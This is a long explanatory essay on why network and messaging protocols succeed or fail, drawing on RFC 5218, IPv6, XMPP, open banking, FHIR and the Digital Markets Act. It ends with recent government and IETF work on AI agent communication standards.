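When agent *i* sends agent *j* an `inform` message with content φ, it means that *i* believes φ and does not believe that *j* already has an opinion, certain or uncertain, about whether φ is true. The message is intended to make *j* believe φ, but *j* cannot check what *i* believes. If a dishonest shop's agent sends `inform` to confirm that a jacket is in stock, the message looks exactly like an honest one.

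In 1998 the computer scientist Michael Singh criticised this approach for depending on private mental states, and proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. The European model contract for EDI already worked much like this. A company's acceptance formed a contract when the message arrived, regardless of the internal state of the computer that sent it.

Commercial use of both languages stayed small. Early KQML had no agreed formal definition of its verbs, so different groups' versions were often incompatible. FIPA-ACL was more precise, and developers could use it for free through JADE, a toolkit from Telecom Italia. But most of its users were researchers, and a company that adopted it alone had no other companies to exchange messages with. Agents also followed rules that programmers had written in advance, so they could rarely use flexible conversation, and a fixed web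 API did the same job with less effort.

### Why meaning and trust are harder than syntax

Companies rarely have a strong reason to care whether asterisks or commas separate the items in an order. Like the ten firms in the earlier example, they benefit from making the same choice, and the main obstacle to doing so is their existing software. Agreeing on what terms mean is harder because the meanings depend on how each company works. If one shop treats a size change as an amendment and another treats it as a return and a new sale, a common definition could force one of them to change its accounts, stock records and refund policy.

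The companies' interests directly conflict over liability. If a late delivery stops a factory and costs it $1,000, a rule that makes the supplier pay saves the factory exactly what it costs the supplier. Agreeing on any liability rule is therefore harder than agreeing on which character separates the fields in a message. Trust depends on who the other company is and how it has behaved, and no message format can establish either.

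Language models could plausibly do much of the work of interpreting meaning. Stedi notes that a clerk can easily tell that one company's "PO No." is another's "Purchase Order #". Models can too, and they can read a shop's API documentation and write the code to use it. They don't need a formal ontology to interpret an ordinary request to change a jacket's size. If the request is ambiguous, a model can ask a question in plain English, whereas a FIPA agent could only reply `not-understood`.

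Stedi argues that companies cannot leave mapping to machine learning, because a program that confuses "Shipper Address" with "Shipping Address" would send goods to the sender's own warehouse. Stedi's undated post probably predates today's models, since it jokes that a person is like AI "except that it actually works". Its warning about mistakes still matters, but the risk depends on how companies use the models. If a model reads each of 100,000 orders separately and misreads one in 1,000, the 100 wrong orders are hard to find among the rest. If the model instead writes one mapping for all the orders, a mistake would affect every order with the same feature, so a few well-chosen test orders could reveal it before any goods were shipped.

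Models help less with information that is missing from the message or with decisions that only the businesses can make. If a message leaves out whether a price includes tax, a model can only guess or send back a question. A brand that prints one gift card per parcel still has to decide what to do when a customer writes a different message for each item.

Even if a model understands a request, the customer may not have authorised it, since a fraudster's agent can write an equally clear one. Someone also has to pay if an agent orders the wrong jacket. EDI partners could settle this in advance by signing a contract, but a personal agent may be dealing with a shop for the first time.

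## Which conditions do successful protocols share, and how strong is the evidence?

Email, the web and electronic orders spread for partly different reasons, and a few histories cannot show which reasons matter in general. Thaler and Aboba looked for a pattern across eight cases. Their 2008 paper, RFC 5218, lists seven factors that help a protocol succeed at first and three more that help it outgrow its original purpose or scale.

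### Getting started

Thaler and Aboba put a real need first, meaning that a protocol's benefits outweigh its costs. Besides new software, a protocol may require new hardware, break the tools operators use to monitor their networks, or force a company to change how it charges customers. A protocol succeeds most easily when every organisation that has to change something also benefits from the change.

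Multicast did not meet this condition. It lets a broadcaster send one copy of a video stream, which routers duplicate where the paths to different viewers divide. If 100 people watch a stream of 5 megabits per second, the broadcaster pays its internet provider to carry 500 megabits per second without multicast, but only 5 with it. The provider would have to upgrade its routers and would then sell a hundredth as much capacity for that stream.

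Incremental deployability is the other leading factor. A protocol does best if one team can install it alone, if it helps when only one end of a connection changes, and if it works with older versions. Multicast between networks also did badly on this factor, because every router between the sender and the viewer had to support it. If a path has ten routers and each independently has a 90% chance of supporting multicast, the chance that they all do is about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

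Four more factors concern openness:

- *Open code.* Anyone can download working software and build on it.
- *Freedom from usage restrictions.* Nobody needs a patent licence or has to pay a fee. Companies often prefer such a technology to a better one with patents attached.
- *Open specification.* Anyone in the world can read the text, and a stable version stays available even if its creator disappears.
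- *Open maintenance.* Everyone whom the protocol affects can comment on later changes and help to make them.

Openness matters most when rival protocols offer similar benefits and are about equally easy to deploy. Thaler and Aboba consider open code more important at the start than open maintenance.

The remaining factor is sound technical design, meaning a simple, modular protocol that copes with failures and has a clear specification. Thaler and Aboba conclude that sound design has "minimal impact on initial success compared with other factors". They add that many successful protocols would not pass the IETF's review today. A new protocol has few users, so scaling problems have yet to appear and attackers rarely target it.

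### Outgrowing the design

Design matters more once a protocol spreads. Thaler and Aboba found that wildly successful protocols tend to be extensible, as HTML was when browser makers added pictures and scripts. These protocols also have no hard limit near the scale their designers planned for. A network that runs well with 1,000 machines but collapses under its own messages at 2,000 will not grow much larger.

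The third factor is sufficient protection against security threats, though a protocol can recover from early weaknesses if people can fix them later. The first version of SSH, which lets people log in to a distant computer over an encrypted connection, allowed an attacker to get between the two machines, and its developers corrected this in the second version. Some early multiplayer games had neither good protection against cheating nor an easy way to add it, and they failed after initial popularity.

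### How the cases score

The table gives Thaler and Aboba's judgements on seven of their eight cases, leaving out the case on the web and Gopher. Network address translation (NAT) lets several devices share one internet address. RADIUS and TACACS+ are rival protocols for checking who may log in to a network. IPX was Novell's rival to IPv4, and WEP encrypted Wi-Fi.

| Case | Net benefit for those who must change | Incrementally deployable | Open code | Technical design | Result |
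|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 against IPX | Both | Neither | IPv4 only | IPv4 fair, IPX better at first | IPv4 won |
| NAT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fair | Succeeded |
| SSH | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fair in version 1 | Succeeded |
| Multicast between networks | Unclear | Poor | Yes | Debatable | Failed |
| WAP | Unclear | Poor | No | Poor | Failed |
| WEP | Yes | Yes | Essentially no | Poor | Succeeded |
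| RADIUS against TACACS+ | Both | Both | RADIUS first, TACACS+ later | RADIUS fair, TACACS+ good | RADIUS won |

Multicast failed although its code, specification and maintenance were all open. WEP spread although it relied on a cipher that was not open, and used it badly. So openness was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Net benefit and incremental deployability match the result in all five cases that involve a single protocol. In the two cases where protocols competed, the rivals were equal on both conditions, and Thaler and Aboba credit openness with deciding the winner. Neither IPv4 nor IPX could spread gradually, but networks were then small enough for everyone on them to switch at once.

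However, the scoring leaves a lot of room for judgement. Thaler and Aboba count an unclear specification against WAP but say that NAT's did no harm at first. The difference is reasonable because a NAT device works alone, while a WAP phone and a WAP gateway come from different makers. But it means that "good technical design" can't be measured the same way in every case. The paper also lists open maintenance among the reasons RADIUS won, even though, in its own scoring, RADIUS initially lacked it.

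Knowing the result can influence such judgements. Multicast's net benefit looks "unclear" after two decades of failure, but its supporters in the early 1990s could have pointed to large savings in bandwidth. Thaler and Aboba also chose the cases themselves, and describe their selection as "sufficient to justify the conclusions". A reader cannot tell how many protocols scored just as well but disappeared.

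### IPv6, the slow upgrade

IPv6, the replacement for IPv4, is a harder test because the need for it was real but distant. It lengthened addresses from 32 bits, which allow about 4.3 billion addresses, to 128 bits, enough for any foreseeable number of devices. But an IPv4 packet has no room for an IPv6 address, so a machine that supports only IPv4 cannot reply to one that has only an IPv6 address.

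The IETF published IPv6 in December 1995 and a transition plan a few months later. Thaler (2017) explains in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* that machines were supposed to run both versions until every machine had IPv6, when IPv4 could be turned off. Anyone who added IPv6 paid to run a second protocol while still needing the first, and could reach no one new because everyone already had IPv4.

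Guérin (2018), in *Network Technology Adoption*, divides the parties into four groups:

- Users rarely notice which version they have, and care only whether their applications work.
- Internet providers pay to upgrade their networks. They gain if they are short of IPv4 addresses.
- Websites gain if enough of their visitors have IPv6 and it works at least as well as IPv4.
- Makers of equipment and software gain if providers and websites demand it.

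For about fifteen years, each of the last three groups had good reason to wait for the others. IPv6 also worked less well than IPv4. In Guérin's US measurements, barely 40% of websites with IPv6 worked as well over it as over IPv4 in 2009, rising to 80% by 2013. In *Quantifying Deployability & Evolvability of Future Internet Architectures via Economic Models*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2018) similarly attribute the failure of most new internet designs to the difficulty of coordinating separate providers rather than to technical faults.

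NAT made it cheaper to put off moving to IPv6. Suppose an internet provider adds a million customers and an IPv4 address costs $20. Giving each customer an address would cost $20 million, but if 20 customers share each one, the provider needs only 50,000 addresses and pays $1 million, plus the cost of the translation equipment. It can do this without asking anyone else to change. Every provider that did so eased the address shortage that was supposed to push people towards IPv6.

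Thaler recalls that some IPv6 supporters also led others to doubt the protocol by exaggerating its security or predicting that addresses would run out years sooner than they did. Tax incentives in Japan and South Korea and mandates in Belgium and Singapore mostly had too little value to drive much deployment.

A coordinated event helped more. If a website switched on IPv6 before its competitors did, visitors with faulty IPv6 connections might leave for a competitor. So on World IPv6 Day in 2011, competing companies switched it on together, planning to switch it off at the end of the day. Some found no problems and left it on. At World IPv6 Launch a year later, websites committed to IPv6 permanently, and large internet providers agreed to enable it for at least 1% of their users.

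IPv6 use then grew mainly through companies that needed addresses. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) explains that older providers had invested heavily in IPv4 and wanted a return on that investment, while for newer ones IPv6 could be the cheaper choice. The Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, for example, built a very large IPv6 network.

Estimates of how far IPv6 has spread in 2026 depend on what people count. On 28 March, the share of users reaching Google over IPv6 passed half for the first time, at 50.10% (Ford, 2026, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*). APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, put the worldwide share of users at 42% in April, after weighting each country by its number of internet users. Adoption varies much more between countries. Ford gives 73% for France and 72% for India, but 10% for Spain and 4% for Egypt. Brazil reached 60%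 in October, according to Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*.

IPv6's share of traffic is lower than its share of users. In China, 77.38% of internet users were active on IPv6 at the end of 2025, but IPv6 carried only 34.55% of traffic in June 2026, according to a Xinhua report by 宫 (2026), *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿*. A phone that can use IPv6 counts as a user even if many of the services it contacts still run on IPv4. The network engineer Randy Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objected that Google's figure mostly reflects people watching YouTube, and put IPv6 at about 10% of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle. Exchange traffic may understate IPv6 use, though, because providers store copies of popular videos inside their own networks, so a video can cross the exchange once and reach thousands of viewers.

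Websites depend on a few large companies for IPv6, as they do for email. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* reports that more than half of the website hosts it covers now support IPv6, largely because big hosting and cloud companies provide it.

Thaler and Aboba suggest waiting 5 to 10 years before declaring a protocol a failure. By that rule, someone could have declared IPv6 a failure in 2005. Two decades later, about half of Google's users have it, but it has not replaced IPv4. Thaler and Aboba's three signs of failure work better for a protocol that nobody uses than for one that many people use alongside its predecessor.

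### Planning for the next version

Thaler advises planners of future transitions to start from what people already run and what each party would gain by changing. A good plan also sets out phases with criteria for moving between them, a way to measure progress and a fallback. Someone needs to explain the plan to people who never read IETF documents. Criteria work better than dates because nobody can impose a timetable on the whole internet.

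Running two versions side by side means that everyone doesn't have to switch on the same day, but it creates other problems. Attackers can choose the weaker version, or pretend not to understand the stronger one so that the other side falls back. A gateway between versions is only a partial solution, because, as Thaler observes, software can often translate differences in format but almost never differences in meaning, the problem companies had with electronic orders.

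Early faults can also do lasting damage. Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), which the IETF standardised in 2001, lets a busy router mark packets as a warning instead of discarding them. When people first tried it, some home routers crashed or restarted. In response, operators configured firewalls to remove the marks or block the packets, and deployment stalled.

The recovery began when makers of server software made a low-risk change that let servers accept ECN if another machine requested it, without making servers request it themselves. Support among the million most popular web servers rose from near zero in 2008 to 11% in 2011 and 65% in late 2014, but routers still had to start marking packets.

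Designers often leave room for future options, but software makers may never test options that nobody uses, so older software fails when someone finally sends a new value. Engineers call this rusting. They prevent it with "grease", meaningless values sent from the start so that developers can find software that mishandles unfamiliar values early. The designers of HTTP/2, the second major version of the web's protocol, added few new places for extensions. Instead, they made it easy for a browser and a server to agree on a whole new version, and tested this with several drafts.

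### What failed proposals have in common

Famous successes are a poor sample, so it helps to study failures too. *Path Aware Networking* (Dawkins, 2021) collects engineers' experience with their own proposals to let computers learn about the network path between them and react to it. Most saw little or no use, and Dawkins writes that their quality "had little to do with" whether people deployed them.

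Integrated Services, proposed in 1994, would have let a video call reserve capacity along its path. Every router that might become a bottleneck had to take part and keep a record of each connection. By 2000, internet providers had increased the capacity of their main links more than fiftyfold, from 45 megabits per second to 2.4 gigabits, which left so much spare capacity that reservations were rarely worth making.

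Quick-Start would have let a computer request a starting speed from the routers on a path, instead of starting slowly and speeding up. Every one of those routers had to approve the request. A rival proposal let the sender start with more data, up to ten packets. It was cruder but required changing only the sender, and most systems adopted it.

Dawkins and the research group sorted their 13 lessons by how widely they apply. They expect six to apply to any such proposal. It must justify a change to a network that already works, reward early adopters, give some benefit when only part of a path supports it, let operators recover their costs, fit their working practices and plan for failure. Whether another five apply depends on the design, for example on whether routers have to remember each connection. The group marked the last two, which concern trust between computers and the routers on the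 path, as "Not Now". For example, an early type of internet message asked a sender to slow down, but the machines that received it rarely checked where it came from, so an attacker could forge it. The IETF eventually told machines to ignore it.

This evidence has the opposite weakness to Thaler and Aboba's, because Dawkins's contributors explained why proposals in their own field failed without comparing them with similar proposals that succeeded. The agreement between the two documents is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Dawkins recommends the earlier paper as background and cites it for several of the lessons.

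### Testing the factors on a larger sample

Statistical studies can include protocols that nobody remembers. The main one is *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* (Nikkhah, Mangal and colleagues, 2017), whose data Guérin, a co-author, also describes. From about 2,500 RFCs that were Proposed or Internet Standards, the researchers drew a sample of some 450, of which 251 remained after cleaning. They labelled each as a success if its target audience had widely adopted it. They also recorded features such as:

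- whether the protocol was new, and if so, whether it faced an established rival
- whether an extension worked with older versions
- whether the whole internet had to adopt it, or only the two ends of a connection
- whether other protocols had to change
- whether it made other protocols more useful, or improved performance, security or scale

They then used logistic regression, a method that estimates how the odds of success vary with each feature. Protocols that made other protocols more useful were more likely to succeed. Those that faced an established rival or didn't work with earlier versions were more likely to fail. The results differed by field. In routing and network management, the features associated with success were improved security and scalability, which suggests that network operators care more about technical merit than Thaler and Aboba's general conclusion implies. Nikkhah,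 Dovrolis and Guérin (2015), in *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?*, had earlier found that backward compatibility was important for extensions and new versions but not for entirely new protocols.

Under the model, IPv6 had a 1.5% chance of success. A hypothetical IPv6 that was backward compatible, could spread gradually and required no changes to other protocols had a 75% chance. But Guérin acknowledges that longer addresses made changes to other protocols almost unavoidable.

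The model probably leaves out something important because it treats a protocol's features as fixed, though IPv6 may instead have been an unlikely success. Guérin describes IPv6 as adding no real value beyond IPv4. That was nearly true in 1995, but it was no longer true for growing mobile operators once the spare IPv4 addresses ran out.

McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, repeated the analysis with more information about the documents, their authors and the email discussions behind them. This information was available for 155 of the 251 RFCs. When comparing a randomly chosen success with a randomly chosen failure, their logistic model rated the success higher about 82% of the time. The figure was 62% with the older features alone, and guessing would give 50%.

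Scope had one of the clearest links to success. The published coefficients and p-values imply that only 5 of the 20 RFCs that called for internet-wide changes succeeded, compared with about 88 of all 155. RFCs that replaced an earlier version of the same protocol did well, as did those that made other protocols more useful. Most author characteristics, such as whether the authors came from several continents, made no clear difference.

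Several problems limit what these numbers can show. McQuistin and colleagues started with 177 features for only 155 documents, so some features would match the results by chance, and picking the best ones can make a model look more accurate than it would be on new protocols. The coefficients also seem to compare each group with even odds rather than with the other RFCs. For example, about 64% of protocols that needed changes only at the two ends succeeded, which counts as significant even though 57% of all the protocols succeeded. The number of later RFCs that cite a document within a year, another useful predictor, may be an early result of success rather than a cause. The people who judged whether a protocol "adds value" could already know what had happened to it.

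The samples also cannot test some of Thaler and Aboba's main claims. Every RFC is an open specification, so the samples contain no closed ones for comparison. Every standard in them had also passed the IETF's review, so they show little about how protocols with poor designs fare. The claims that openness matters and that quality matters little at first therefore rest mostly on the hand-picked cases. There is better evidence that a protocol struggles when many independent organisations must change, especially if something already does the job. The cases, the failed proposals, the history of IPv6 and the regressions all support this.

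A study published by the RFC Editor drew 20 RFCs from 2018 at random and followed each from its first draft to its use. This sample is fairer than a selection of famous cases, but 20 documents are too few to separate the effects of seven or more factors.

Agreement also takes time. McQuistin and colleagues found that RFCs published in 2020 had taken an average of 1,170 days from first draft, compared with 469 days in 2001. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) models how committees reach consensus and tests the model on IETF data. It links a slowdown between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would gain from a standard, which grew as the internet became commercial. Companies whose products depended on the outcome had more reason to hold out for their preferred version.

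Conflict is probably not the only cause of the longer delays since then, because newer RFCs also set more requirements and depend on more earlier documents. McQuistin and colleagues found no clear relationship between how long an RFC took and whether people deployed it. But they could count only published documents, which exclude proposals that took so long that their supporters gave up or adopted something else.

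## What can governments and dominant companies do to a standard?

A government can order companies to follow a standard, and a company with enough users can make a standard more or less likely to succeed by adopting or dropping it. Either can cut short the kind of committee bargaining that slows the IETF, but people do not always use the result. The table compares five government rules.

| Rule | What it required | Who had to build something | What followed |
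|---|---|---|---|
| US purchasing rule for OSI (GOSIP), 1990 | Agencies had to ask for OSI when buying network equipment | Suppliers | Suppliers shipped OSI, and agencies mostly used TCP/IP |
| UK open banking order, 2017 | One common interface to customers' accounts | The nine largest banks | Over 15 million users by July 2025 |
| EU payment rules (PSD2), from 2018 | Access to accounts, in a format banks could choose | Every bank with online payment accounts | Several formats, with intermediaries joining them up |
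| US health-record rule, 2020 | An interface using a named version of FHIR | Makers of certified record software | The interface is common, but patients mostly use hospitals' own portals |
| EU Digital Markets Act, from 2024 | Links to WhatsApp and Messenger for rivals that ask | Meta, and each rival | Two small apps had signed up to WhatsApp by November 2025 |

### Buying OSI without using it

The US government tried to move its agencies to OSI, the official rival to the internet's protocols, through the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP). OSI had so many options that two products could both comply and still not work together, so the 1988 profile picked a fixed set, including X.400 for mail. From August 1990, federal agencies had to ask for GOSIP compliance when they bought new network equipment or made a major upgrade.

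The rule covered only what agencies bought. An agency could order computers with OSI software, satisfy the rule, and keep using TCP/IP to reach everyone it already dealt with. In the ten-firm example, this is like making every firm pay the adoption cost of 5 without giving it any partners. Agencies could also get waivers. In 1995 the government dropped the requirement and let them choose internet protocols.

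The Defense Department had done much better with TCP/IP itself. It told every site on the ARPANET to switch by 1 January 1983, and during 1982 the operators temporarily shut off the old protocol to show they meant it. Some sites took a few more months to switch. The department controlled the network, which had only a few hundred computers, so it could cut off anyone who refused.

### Open banking in Britain and the EU

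Suppose Ada wants a budgeting app to read her bank account. Before open banking, she would have had to give the app her banking password so it could log in as her. With open banking, the app sends her to the bank's site, where she logs in and approves the request. The bank then gives the app a token, a string of characters that lets it read the account but not, say, change her address.

Britain's competition authority concluded in 2016 that the big banks did not have to work hard enough to keep their customers. In 2017 it ordered the nine largest to pay for a new body, Open Banking Limited, to write one interface standard, and then to offer that interface to authorised companies. The service opened in January 2018, though several banks were late. Open Banking Limited counted 1 million users in January 2020, 10 million in July 2024 and over 15 million in July 2025, though someone who uses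 the service with two banks may be counted twice. In March 2025 customers made 31 million payments this way, roughly 7% of the number that went through Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) gave authorised companies a similar right of access, and applied to every bank with online payment accounts. Its technical rules, in force since September 2019, specified what a bank's interface had to do but left the format to the banks. Groups of banks wrote several formats, including one from the Berlin Group, one in France and one in Poland. A bank could also comply by adapting the website its customers already used. Many app makers now pay an intermediary that maintains connections to thousands of banks, much as businesses pay Zapier to connect their software.

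The EU has no monthly count like the British one, so the two are hard to compare in numbers. In a 2023 review, the European Commission found that the interfaces varied in quality and that companies still met obstacles. The Commission proposed stricter requirements but decided against a single format, partly because banks had already paid for the existing interfaces. Parliament and the member states reached a deal on the new rules in November 2025.

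Britain probably had other advantages besides the single format. Nine banks in one country are easier to supervise than thousands across the EU, and the UK tax authority helped by accepting open banking payments from 2021. Even so, Britain took more than seven years to reach 15 million users.

### Health records in the United States

Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) is a standard from HL7, an organisation that writes standards for health data. It divides a medical record into units such as a patient, a prescription or an allergy, which programs fetch over HTTP. An app might ask for Ada's allergies at:

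`https://hospital.example/fhir/AllergyIntolerance?patient=123`

The government had first tried to require an outcome. In the 2010s it paid hospitals and doctors more than $30 billion to adopt electronic records. One condition was that more than 5% of a hospital's patients view, download or send their records online. Hospitals objected that they could not make patients log in, and in 2015 the government reduced the requirement to a single patient.

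The 2020 rule required makers of certified record software to offer a FHIR 4.0.1 interface by the end of 2022. Each company could comply on its own, without patients' cooperation, and an inspector could check compliance by sending requests and reading the replies.

The rule also extended a practice that market leaders had already begun. Apple had been using FHIR since January 2018 to let iPhone users collect their records from hospitals, and the largest software makers already supported an early version. This made the government's task much easier than it had been with GOSIP, which started from nothing.

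Patients' use of FHIR is harder to judge. In a federal survey, 65% of Americans said they had looked at their medical records online in 2024, but this figure includes people who used hospitals' own portals, which don't need FHIR. Another drawback of naming a version in the rule is that software makers still have to support the fourth release, even though HL7 published a fifth in 2023.

### Messaging under the Digital Markets Act

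The EU's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on very large platforms. Among messaging services, these duties apply to Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger, but the European Commission decided in February 2024 that they do not apply to Apple's iMessage.

A rival service that wants to connect has to ask Meta, which publishes the technical terms and must make the link work within three months of a reasonable request, free of charge and without weakening encryption. The requirement first covered text messages, pictures and files between two people. It expanded to group chats in September 2025 and will expand to voice and video calls in September 2027.

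In November 2025 Meta announced that WhatsApp users in Europe would be able to opt in to exchanging messages with two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiku. Signal and Threema, two better-known rivals, had already refused to connect, mainly because they did not want to weaken their privacy protections. A rival that connects also has to build to Meta's terms, and it gives people one less reason to install its app. Users lose little when a rival refuses, since they can keep several free messaging apps on one phone.

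In March 2025 the European Commission listed individual iPhone features that Apple must open to other makers' devices, such as showing notifications on their watches, and set a deadline for each.

### Why a named interface and a named party help

Requiring named companies to adopt a standard removes the coordination problem on their side of the market. Each British bank had to build the interface whatever the others did, so app makers didn't have to guess how many banks would join. It was also easier to compel nine banks than to persuade thousands of app makers, just as it was easier to start with the smaller side in the earlier example of agent makers and businesses.

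Naming a specific interface makes the duty enforceable. If the rule requires `AllergyIntolerance` to return a patient's allergies, anyone can test whether it does, whereas people can argue about what counts as meeting a general duty to be open. Under PSD2, a bank could comply and still be expensive to connect to.

Neither condition creates demand. GOSIP described its interface precisely, but it placed the duty on buyers, who had no use for the product. The Digital Markets Act names the party with the duty, but most of the obvious beneficiaries have declined interoperability. Five cases from different governments and industries cannot prove a rule, but in the two most successful, another party was already waiting to use the interface.

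### Did Google kill XMPP?

The Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol (XMPP) does for chat roughly what SMTP does for email. Ada's server finds Ben's through DNS and sends something like:

`<message to="ben@south.example"><body>Has the jacket come?</body></message>`

XMPP began in 1999 as an open-source project called Jabber, and the IETF published it in 2004. Google built its chat service, Google Talk, on XMPP in August 2005 and opened it to other servers in January 2006. Someone with a Gmail address could then chat with someone at a university that ran its own server. In May 2013 Google introduced a replacement, Hangouts, which did not connect to other servers. Google shut down the remaining links in June 2017.

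In a widely read 2023 essay, the Belgian developer Lionel Dricot, who writes as Ploum, argued that Google killed the messaging standard XMPP by adopting it and then abandoning it. Google's software followed the standard imperfectly, so volunteers spent their time working around its flaws. Users drifted to Gmail because it was easy and still let them reach everyone. When Google left, the people who had stayed on independent servers lost most of their contacts. Dricot was warning operators of federated social networks not to welcome Meta.

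The details are plausible, but other causes probably mattered more. XMPP had few ordinary users before Google joined, so most of the users it lost when Google left were ones Google had brought. WhatsApp had 400 million monthly users by December 2013, and none of them could use it to message people on Google Talk or any XMPP server. They would probably still have chosen WhatsApp if Google had kept its links to other XMPP servers open, since Google's own chat services lost to WhatsApp too.

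Phones were a further difficulty for XMPP, which was designed for computers with a steady connection. Phones lose signal, need to save battery and share conversations with laptops. Developers wrote extensions to handle these problems, but each was optional, and two apps often supported different ones. WhatsApp started from a modified form of XMPP and solved the same problems quickly because it controlled both the app and the servers and did not federate with other services.

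Spam also played a part. In early 2013 Google began blocking chat invitations from other servers, citing spam, and the Free Software Foundation protested.

Google could drop XMPP more easily than it could drop email. Suppose 95% of Google users' chats are with other Google users, while 60% of their emails go to or come from other providers. Dropping XMPP would then block 5% of their chats, but dropping SMTP would block 60% of their emails. A federated standard is therefore safest when even its largest member needs the others. XMPP survives in company chat systems, video conferencing and online games, mostly within single organisations.

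### Patents and promises

A company can also control a standard through patents. A patent is essential to a standard if nobody can follow the specification without using the invention. While a committee is still choosing between designs, the owner of a patented design can't ask for much in royalties. Once thousands of products depend on that design, the owner can ask for much more. Economists call this hold-up.

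In 2010 Motorola asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of each product that used its Wi-Fi patents, and another 2.25% for its patents on the H.264 video standard. On a $200 games console, each fee came to $4.50. Motorola had promised the standards bodies to license its patents on reasonable terms, and in 2013 a US judge used that promise to set the two fees at about 4 cents per console in total.

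Standards bodies have different rules on patents. W3C requires members of a working group to license essential patents for free. ISO and the ITU accept licences that are either free or carry a reasonable fee. The IETF makes participants disclose relevant patents they know of, and working groups can take the licensing terms into account when choosing a design. None of these rules binds a patent owner who never took part.

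Open-source licences give partial protection against patent claims. Under the Apache licence, which many agent projects use, contributors let everyone use their patents in the software they contributed to. A company that writes its own software from the specification may not have the same permission, so a protocol needs a licence for its specification as well as its code.

### What a neutral foundation can guarantee

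Anthropic and Google have both moved their agent protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. A company making such a transfer usually hands over the project's name, website and code repository. It can then no longer close the official version or stop a rival from using the name on the same terms as everyone else.

Who controls a technology can matter a lot to competitors. In 2014, developers of Node.js, a popular tool for running JavaScript on servers, objected to one company's control over the project and started a rival version. The two groups reunited in 2015 under a new foundation.

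The rights a company keeps also matter. Oracle gave its Java EE software for business systems to the Eclipse Foundation in 2017 but kept the Java trademark. The two could not agree on how the foundation could use names beginning with `javax`, so the foundation renamed the software Jakarta EE and changed those names to begin with `jakarta`. Developers had to update their programs.

A foundation also doesn't control the reasons people use a standard. Publishers adopted AMP, Google's format for fast mobile pages, largely because Google reserved a prominent place in its mobile search results for AMP pages. The project moved to the OpenJS Foundation in 2019. In 2021 Google opened that place to other pages, and many publishers abandoned AMP. Even when a foundation's technical rules are neutral, most of the people writing the protocol may still work for its original owner, which can stop paying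 them.

### Official work on agent standards

No government requires companies to use a particular agent protocol. The US is encouraging the industry's own protocols instead. On 17 February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), started a programme to avoid "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption", according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the guidelines are voluntary, and the National Science Foundation will fund open-source projects, including agent protocols.

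CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). NIST has since renamed it CAISSI, for "Super Intelligence", and it used that name on 24 November in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) describes another of its projects, which deals with barriers to using agents in sectors such as healthcare and finance.

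The most concrete work concerns identity. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper published on 5 February 2026, asked companies how they identify agents and what support they see for the Model Context Protocol. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post that draws on the replies, concludes that existing standards should be the foundation. It recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, such as ten minutes' permission to change the size on one order. It also favours tokens that work only for the program that received them, so a thief can't use them. Asking the user to approve every step is a poor substitute, because people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading.

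NIST admits that consumers' agents are harder to handle than a company's own. A company can register its own agents but has little control over one that a customer brings. If the customer has shared a password, the company may be unable to tell the agent from the person. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is in the early stages of developing credentials that link agents to their users. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the concept paper's project doesn't aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions might. That leaves out much of the jacket example, in which the shop has never dealt with the agent's maker. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series, followed on 27 October.

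W3C's AI Agent Protocol Community Group was meeting by autumn 2025 (W3C, *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by subject*, 2025). Anyone can join such a group, but its reports are not W3C standards.

European bodies have mostly worked on questions other than how AI agents exchange messages. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, for example, are writing standards on matters such as risk management and record-keeping to support the EU's AI Act. The Digital Markets Act is more relevant, because in January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings under it to specify how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android features as its own assistant, Gemini.

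The IETF has gone furthest towards an official agent protocol. In *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, Rosenberg and Jennings (2025) divided the field into links between agents and people, agents and APIs, and agents and other agents. They saw little need for new standards for links between agents and people. A side meeting in Montreal that autumn drew 125 people in person and about as many online, according to the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026). A further session on 18 March 2026 was meant to map related work inside and outside the IETF, and is listed in the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*.

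Two narrower efforts are also under way. On 23 October 2025, IESG's *WG Action* (2025) announced Web Bot Auth, a working group that is developing ways for bots to prove their identity to websites. Another IETF meeting, in July 2026, considered how agents find one another. The official responsible insisted on a narrow scope, while one participant objected to leaving out trust because some of the agents people discover will be malicious.

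The main proposal came up in Vienna on 23 July 2026. Its supporters came from Nokia and Cisco and from three Chinese companies, Huawei, Alibaba and China Mobile. They wanted a new layer to keep track of a long interaction that involves several companies and several kinds of media. Suppose an agent is booking a business trip and the user says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The cancellation has to reach the right company, perhaps through several other agents, without disturbing the rest. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) records these non-binding shows of hands:

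| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
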